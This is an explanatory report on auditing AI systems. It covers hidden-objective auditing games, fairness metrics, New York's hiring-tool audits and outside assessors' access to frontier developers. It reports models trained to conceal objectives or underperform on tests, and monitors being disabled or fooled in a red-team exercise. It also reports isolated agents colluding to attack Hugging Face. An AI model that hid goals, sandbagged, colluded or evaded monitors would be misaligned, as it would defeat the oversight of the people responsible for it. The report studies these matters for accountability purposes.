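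In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an ordinary interface, did not.

This was early evidence for Casper and colleagues' position, but one losing team is a very small sample. The successful teams had training data as well as weights, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In a similar game that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

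Games like these are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

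| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the opening words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

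The three best tools all worked without looking inside the model. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools, which examine the model's internals, helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions of the model.

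White-box tools sometimes helped, but they often produced more material than the agent could use or sent it after false leads. The models that researchers had altered to be more "honest" often reported faults they didn't have. These results qualify the 2024 argument, because they suggest that access to a model's internals is valuable only to an auditor with good tools and the skill to interpret their output. An expert human team or a stronger AI agent might do much better with the same access. The results don't support ordinary black-box audits either, since most chatbot users can't write the opening words of the model's reply or have it continue raw text.

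The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden objective would resemble.

These success rates can be used to estimate how much a clean report should reassure us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58% of hidden objectives, a clean report reduces the chance from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Assuming no false alarms is generous. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would flag a model that had nothing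 to find.

### Two definitions of fairness on the same data

An auditor with perfect access and unlimited data would still have to decide what to measure. American courts have used the COMPAS software to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending regardless of race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe how one auditing tool confirmed both claims.

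In a hypothetical example, software labels some people in two groups as high-risk, and the auditor later learns who reoffended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People labelled high-risk | 600 | 200 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 420 of 600 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 80 of 400 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
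| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (9%) |

The software meets the developer's standard of fairness because, in both groups, people labeled "high-risk" have a 70% chance of reoffending and people labeled "low-risk" have a 20% chance. It fails ProPublica's standard because someone in group A who won't reoffend is about four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as someone in group B who won't reoffend.

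The developer can't fix one problem without creating another. Suppose it cuts the wrong labels in group A to 9% as well, which is 43 people, and keeps the high-risk label 70% accurate. It can then label only 100 of the 500 reoffenders in group A as high-risk. The other 400 are labeled low-risk. People with that label now reoffend 47% of the time in group A and 20% of the time in group B, so "low-risk" no longer means the same thing for both groups. This conflict arises whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the software makes mistakes.

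Statistics can't determine which standard is right. A judge may care most that a label means the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would never have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled. An auditor can report both figures, but someone with public authority should choose the legal standard, preferably before seeing the results. Otherwise the company can pick whichever measure makes its product look best. Some laws set the standard in advance, as New York City's does for hiring software.

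Safety is harder still. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that much research on it relies on people knowing unsafe behaviour when they see it.

### Changes after the audit

Auditors may need thousands of prompts to detect whether an update has made a model worse. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is only 23%. A developer could therefore release an update that doubles its model's failure rate, repeat its usual safety test and honestly report no significant change.

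New tools can make a system riskier even if the model stays the same. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of its answers. The developer then lets it browse the web and make purchases, and a typical task now takes 50 steps. If each step has the same 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of tasks will contain one. The mistakes may also do more harm, since the chatbot can now spend money on the wrong thing.

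New users can have a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations in English and once in 100 in Swahili. If 1% of conversations are in Swahili, the overall failure rate is about 0.02%. If the company expands in East Africa and the share reaches 20%, the rate rises tenfold to about 0.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. Users can also do things the testers never thought of. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within a day of its launch in 2016 because people had got it to post racist messages.

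Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep monitoring systems after release, and to treat the results as estimates with a margin of error. This is sensible, but it creates statistical problems. An auditor who checks a good system every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but the auditor then takes longer to detect real problems unless they collect more data.

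The auditor often can't find out whether the system was right. An employer, for example, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Continuous monitoring also requires the company to keep supplying data, which is a much bigger request than permission to run tests for a week.

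## What audits of deployed AI systems have found and changed

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, so it offers more evidence than most places about what compulsory AI audits achieve. The results are poor, as few employers have posted an audit and the city has hardly checked the ones that exist. Some audits that outsiders ran without a company's permission have led to more change.

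### How New York's bias audit works

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

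The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups, as in the earlier résumé example. The law requires a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. In this invented example, the software screens 1,000 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
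| Men | 500 | 148 | 29.6% | 0.99 |
| Women | 500 | 150 | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| White | 800 | 248 | 31.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 50 | 25.0% | 0.81 |
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30.0% | 0.94 |
| White women | 400 | 128 | 32.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 28 | 28.0% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 100 | 22 | 22.0% | 0.69 |

The software selects men and women at nearly the same rate, and the ratio for black applicants as a whole just meets the four-fifths rule of thumb. But it selects black women much less often than white women, a gap that appears only when applicants are grouped by both race and sex.

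The employer could post these figures and keep using the software, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but someone would have to bring a case.

For tools that give each candidate a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias in who gets selected. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 130 are men and 70 are women. The selection rates are then 13% and 7%, a ratio of 0.54, which the auditor doesn't have to report.

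### What employers posted

In the law's first months, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. Their 2024 paper, *Null Compliance*, reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. Many of these documents were in places where a job seeker would be unlikely to look.

In a larger search for *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the old results. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13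 of 25 reports from 2023.

The two studies counted bias differently, which can make their results seem to conflict. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The reports in the first study had about 30 ratios each, so a 4% rate is roughly one low ratio per report. An employer or a critic could therefore cite accurate figures to make bias look rare or common.

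Neither figure is very reliable, because many applicants don't state their race or sex and auditors leave them out of the ratios. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for more than half of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. In the example above, suppose another 100 applicants gave no details and all were black men. If the software rejected them all, the selection rate for black men would be 28 out of 200, or 14%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.88 to 0.44. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 2.

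On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure was 28%, which is still high enough that a reader shouldn't treat a ratio of 0.85 as a pass.

Some of the audits revealed little about the employer's own hiring. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit containing little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found several companies whose audits of tools from the vendor HireVue had many identical results. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. In at least one case, the test data were scores from a random-number generator, which can't reveal anything about the tool.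 Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. If an employer bases 30% of its decision on the software's score, 30% on experience and 40% on an interview, the law doesn't cover the tool, even though the score could easily determine who gets the job.

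According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the law as first proposed covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version was narrower. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they don't have to publish that decision. When an employer's website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses an exempt one, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nobody can calculate what share of employers comply, because nobody knows how many have to.

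An employer unsure whether the law covers it has good reasons to decide that it's exempt. Posting a bad ratio on its website would help any rejected applicant who wanted to sue, while it would be penalised for posting nothing only if the city noticed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

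### The city's own checks

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. According to DLA Piper, the department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

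The department mostly waited for complaints, and very few came. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Better call handling wouldn't solve this, because applicants who don't know about the software won't complain about it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that structured reviews are often the only way to detect violations.

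The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its early priorities. In a speech last autumn, Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. If the department starts issuing penalties, that will help show whether the law failed because of its design or because nobody enforced it.

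Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, is partly based on New York's but requires detailed notices instead of bias audits. Courts may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, so some employers will have a reason to test voluntarily.

### DNA software that met the standard

Local Law 144 at least specifies a calculation. In American crime laboratories, auditors have a formal standard that leaves much more to their discretion.

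Many crime-scene samples contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how much more likely the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. Laboratories have used STRmix, one of the two leading programs, in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. Before a laboratory uses such software in criminal cases, it tests the software on samples whose contributors are known. Since 2020 a national standard, ASB 018, has set requirements for these tests, and judges can treat compliance as a sign that the evidence is reliable.

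*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* analyses five audits of STRmix, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. The researchers listed everything the standard said a laboratory "shall" do, gave each requirement its most permissive reading, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five audits passed. The researchers then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve and compared that with what the laboratories had done.

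Its main purpose is to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle, so that laboratories don't use it on the others. None of the five audits set such limits. When the software wrongly linked people to a sample or wrongly excluded them, the reports tended to describe the results as "not unexpected". In the Maryland laboratory's tests, the software gave false positives for up to 1.3% of people who hadn't contributed to a sample, and missed up to 16% of those who had. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, but hadn't said beforehand what results it expected.

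The laboratories could do this because the standard requires them to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of certain errors, but doesn't define an unacceptable result. It also treats the software and its user separately, even though an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. In one New York audit, users underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number in their main accuracy tests, which would make it look more reliable than it is in real cases.

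The paper deliberately reads the standard permissively, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of the audits. Three of the audits predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. Two of the paper's co-authors often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software, so they have an interest in its findings. Even so, the study shows that an audit can meet every requirement of a standard and still omit the finding the standard is meant to produce.

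That finding can affect whether courts admit the software's results. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, courts excluded them because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratories' own tests. A defendant can't make that argument if the laboratory never set limits.

### Published audits often lack an auditor or a standard

The DNA laboratories audited software they wanted to use, and in at least one case the developer appears to have done much of the auditing. Such arrangements are common in the research literature. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and selected 58 that proposed, conducted or reviewed audits of how AI components work together or with their surroundings. They compared these with aviation, where such audits require an independent outside auditor and a fixed standard.

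More than half of the 58 documents don't identify the auditor. Nearly three-quarters describe an internal approach, often because only insiders had access to the data and the model. Fewer than 5% (at most two documents) refer to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents assess 33 different qualities, from technical performance to trust, so two systems that each "passed an audit" might have been assessed on entirely different qualities.

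About two-thirds of the documents propose a method rather than apply one, and the review searched mainly academic databases up to November 2024. It is therefore better evidence of what researchers mean by "audit" than of what commercial audit firms do. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of these audits are closer to evaluations.

### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers dozens of duties, including rules on the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous year.

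The first reports came out in late 2024. Google and Meta both hired EY, which also audits their financial accounts, so EY stood to lose much more than one contract. TikTok hired KPMG, and X hired FTI Consulting. The foundation that runs Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, one of the most common auditors of hiring tools in New York.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and several platforms received negative opinions despite passing on most duties. These opinions are harsher than anything in the New York audits, and they suggest that auditors who depend on a client's fees will report failures when they have to give a verdict on each duty.

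The audits were less useful on the hardest questions. The Act requires platforms to reduce serious risks, such as harm to children or elections, through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but doesn't define those words. Auditors relied partly on definitions the platforms had written. Some also declined to reach a conclusion about duties that the European Commission was already investigating. An auditor would understandably not want to contradict the regulator, but an independent opinion would have been most valuable on those duties.

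A platform whose audit report is not fully positive has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. New York employers don't have to do this. The platform must also publish its response, so outsiders can check the following year whether it did what it promised.

It is much less clear that the audits have helped the Commission enforce the law. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any audit reports existed. When it provisionally found in July 2025 that the shopping site Temu had broken the Act, it relied partly on mystery shoppers, who had found that people were very likely to come across unsafe products, including baby toys. The Commission may well use audit reports to decide what to investigate, but its main evidence in these two cases came from elsewhere.

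### Audits without the company's permission

Researchers have used the same approach on AI systems for years. The best-known example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit of face-analysis services. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and had services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classify each face as male or female. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

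Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that the first audit hadn't named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
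| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The two companies added in the second audit had error rates close to those the first three had started with. This is some of the best evidence that an AI audit changed a product, because the second audit used the same photographs and included companies that the first had not publicized.

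This comparison isn't a proper experiment, since nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they might also have improved. The named companies could have focused on doing well on this kind of photograph. Amazon decided to stop selling its face recognition to the police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so that decision can't be credited to the audit alone.

A more recent audit got a response in less than two weeks. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation of Instacart, a grocery-delivery company that let shops run price experiments with AI-based software. More than 400 volunteers looked up the same products from the same shops at the same time and were often offered different prices, which for some items varied by as much as 23%. Instacart said that the tests were random and didn't use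 personal data. After heavy criticism and a Reuters report that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating, the company ended the tests.

Audits of this kind work only on systems that outsiders can use. Outsiders can compare grocery prices, but they cannot easily test the software a company uses to rank job applicants or a model it runs only internally. Frontier developers decide how much of their unreleased systems outside assessors may see. Companies can also try to block auditors, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political adverts on its platform.

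### Why some audits changed conduct

Whether an audit changes anything depends more on who sets its scope than on the auditor's formal independence. New York's law requires independent auditors, but most of their reports seem to have changed nothing. Employers there largely decide whether they need an audit at all, and the DNA laboratories decided what would count as a failure. Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, chose which companies to test and what to measure.

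The other difference is what happened after the audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* defines accountability as the power to demand information, discuss it with the party responsible, and impose a sanction. Local Law 144 produces some information, but applicants have nobody to discuss it with and the city has rarely threatened a sanction. The face-analysis companies had business customers who could switch to competitors, and a fault they could fix by improving the product. Instacart faced angry shoppers and a federal investigation. Audits that the public never hears about can still have consequences if a judge or regulator has to act on them, as the two excluded DNA results show.

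This comparison probably makes the uninvited audits look more effective than they are. People remember the ones that embarrassed a large company, and plenty of others have surely had no effect. Uninvited audits also can't replace compulsory audits of hiring software, which outsiders can't test.

New York could, however, make its compulsory audits more like the ones that worked. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, and that the agency publish them all on one website. The city could also require any employer that uses automated screening to disclose this, even if the employer thinks its tool is exempt, and to explain any impact ratio below 0.8. It could then send fictitious applications to some of these employers and compare the results with what their auditors reported.

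## What outside assessors of frontier developers have been allowed to see

In 2026 several frontier developers let outsiders examine unreleased models. Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028, so these examinations took place only on terms the companies accepted.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers.

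At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, where the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At these levels, the auditor would make fewer and fewer assumptions, and at level 4 it could rule out any deception by the company that would change the audit's conclusions.

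Suppose a developer claims that it tests whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before its staff can use the model. A level 1 auditor might repeat the test on one model and read the company's account of the original test. A level 2 auditor might also interview the testers and compare their records with the dates on which staff began using each model. At level 4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company had no undisclosed models, perhaps by accounting for all the computing power it had used.

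The scale's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations whose work it would grade. These staff know better than most what is practical, but they also benefit from a scale on which the best current work counts as an acceptable baseline.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw audit firms' accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and specialties, so that an expert in computer security wouldn't automatically qualify to assess a model on biology.

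The "auditor of auditors" would have power over auditors but not over developers, who have so far set most of the limits on what auditors can see. It could still help by forbidding accredited auditors to accept terms below some minimum. A similar rule already bars financial auditors from giving a clean opinion if the client withholds important evidence.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR is a donation-funded nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

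METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down.

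Outsiders couldn't have learned this from the models sold to the public. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, so the result is less serious than it sounds.

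METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence it could publish but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Taking part was voluntary, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline. The report does not cover developers outside the four, such as xAI.

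### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face together. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

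The two sides agreed that the investigation would address seven questions, about matters such as the models involved, their instructions, their reasoning and whether they had concealed anything. Six closely resembled questions METR had already suggested for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

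**Time and data.** Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI added a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

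The extra data made the team's report considerably more accurate than it would have been if OpenAI had held them to the original two days. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during the last visit.

The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff and received a copy of the agents' messages. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The researchers saw no sign otherwise, but they couldn't check independently.

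METR took no fee, as is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It needed the models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. To read 1,300 transcripts in six days, each researcher would have had to read about 70 a day. The team therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR acknowledges that Sol made errors and that it can't rule out that Sol misled the team.

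OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

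METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI invited the researchers voluntarily and shared more when they asked. The public got a detailed account from people who had read much of the evidence and said where it was weak.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with bringing in respected outsiders but object that it decided "who the investigators were and what they saw". They also point out that the agents' activity began weeks before the period the team could examine and continued well after it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, agrees that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer for such investigations.

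OpenAI probably deserves the credit, but the critics are right about the arrangement. It excluded some of the most important questions for anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's safeguards. An airline can't stop crash investigators from asking whether the same fault has occurred before. Here, the agreed questions didn't include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, even though a footnote in METR's report mentions that several OpenAI researchers had noticed similar behaviour since at least May.

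### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving it. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

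METR published its first results from this closer access on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on staffing, computing power, test results and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

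METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI that speeds up its own development leaves people less time to notice and fix safety problems.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help competitors develop AI faster, which is a serious concern. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

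For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. The work began two months before that announcement, so it may have been done under older terms. METR's later reports should show whether the narrower rules make much difference.

METR also used a private version and other internal data to review part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Of all METR's work in 2026, this comes closest to an audit in the strict sense, because it checks a company's published claims and reaches a conclusion about them. It also gave the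 public a second opinion on Anthropic's own judgement.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The comparison does fail on this point, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But METR is more useful to the public in one respect, because it publishes its reports, while American bank examiners' reports are confidential by law.

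### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The access appears much more restricted than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

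Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, details one agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will spend six weeks from early December examining whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models and read their raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents. OpenAI decides whether to give them more access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

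Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is a good rule that every assessor could copy, because it makes refusals public without revealing the company's secrets. Transluce can also take disagreements to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found a similar danger in another unreleased model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. That might be enough if the committee acted, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

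Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a longer pilot. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training gives models a reason to undermine human control, whether models try to undermine it in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The pilot at least lets Apollo examine those earlier stages.

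Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's commitment. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

### How the terms compare

| | METR at four companies | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
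|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to March 2026 | July to August 2026 | August to October 2026 | From December 2026 |
| Scope | Rogue agents inside the companies | Seven questions about one incident | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Top internal models and some company information | About 1,300 transcripts and nine staff, but not the main model | Internal data and about 15 interviews | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
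| Time on site | One researcher for several weeks, at Anthropic | Six days | Eleven weeks | Six weeks |
| Payment | No fee | No fee, about $400,000 of free model use | No fee, free model use | No fee, free computing power |
| Company's control over publication | Approves non-public evidence | Can redact non-public information | Can redact non-public information | Can request redactions, no results on internal-only models |
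| Power to compel evidence | None | None | None | None |

In all four cases, the company could refuse any question because the assessor's only alternative was to walk away. The threat to leave can give an assessor some leverage, since a company that has publicly promised outside scrutiny would look bad if a respected assessor left and explained why.

METR's work at the four companies and at Anthropic has some features of assurance level 2, because it used a lot of non-public information and looked beyond a single model. But METR concentrated on a small part of what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover, which includes misuse, information security, social harms and models that behave in unintended ways. The Transluce pilot is closer to level 1. None of the four arrangements would let an assessor rule out serious deception by the company.

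### Whether free work is independent work

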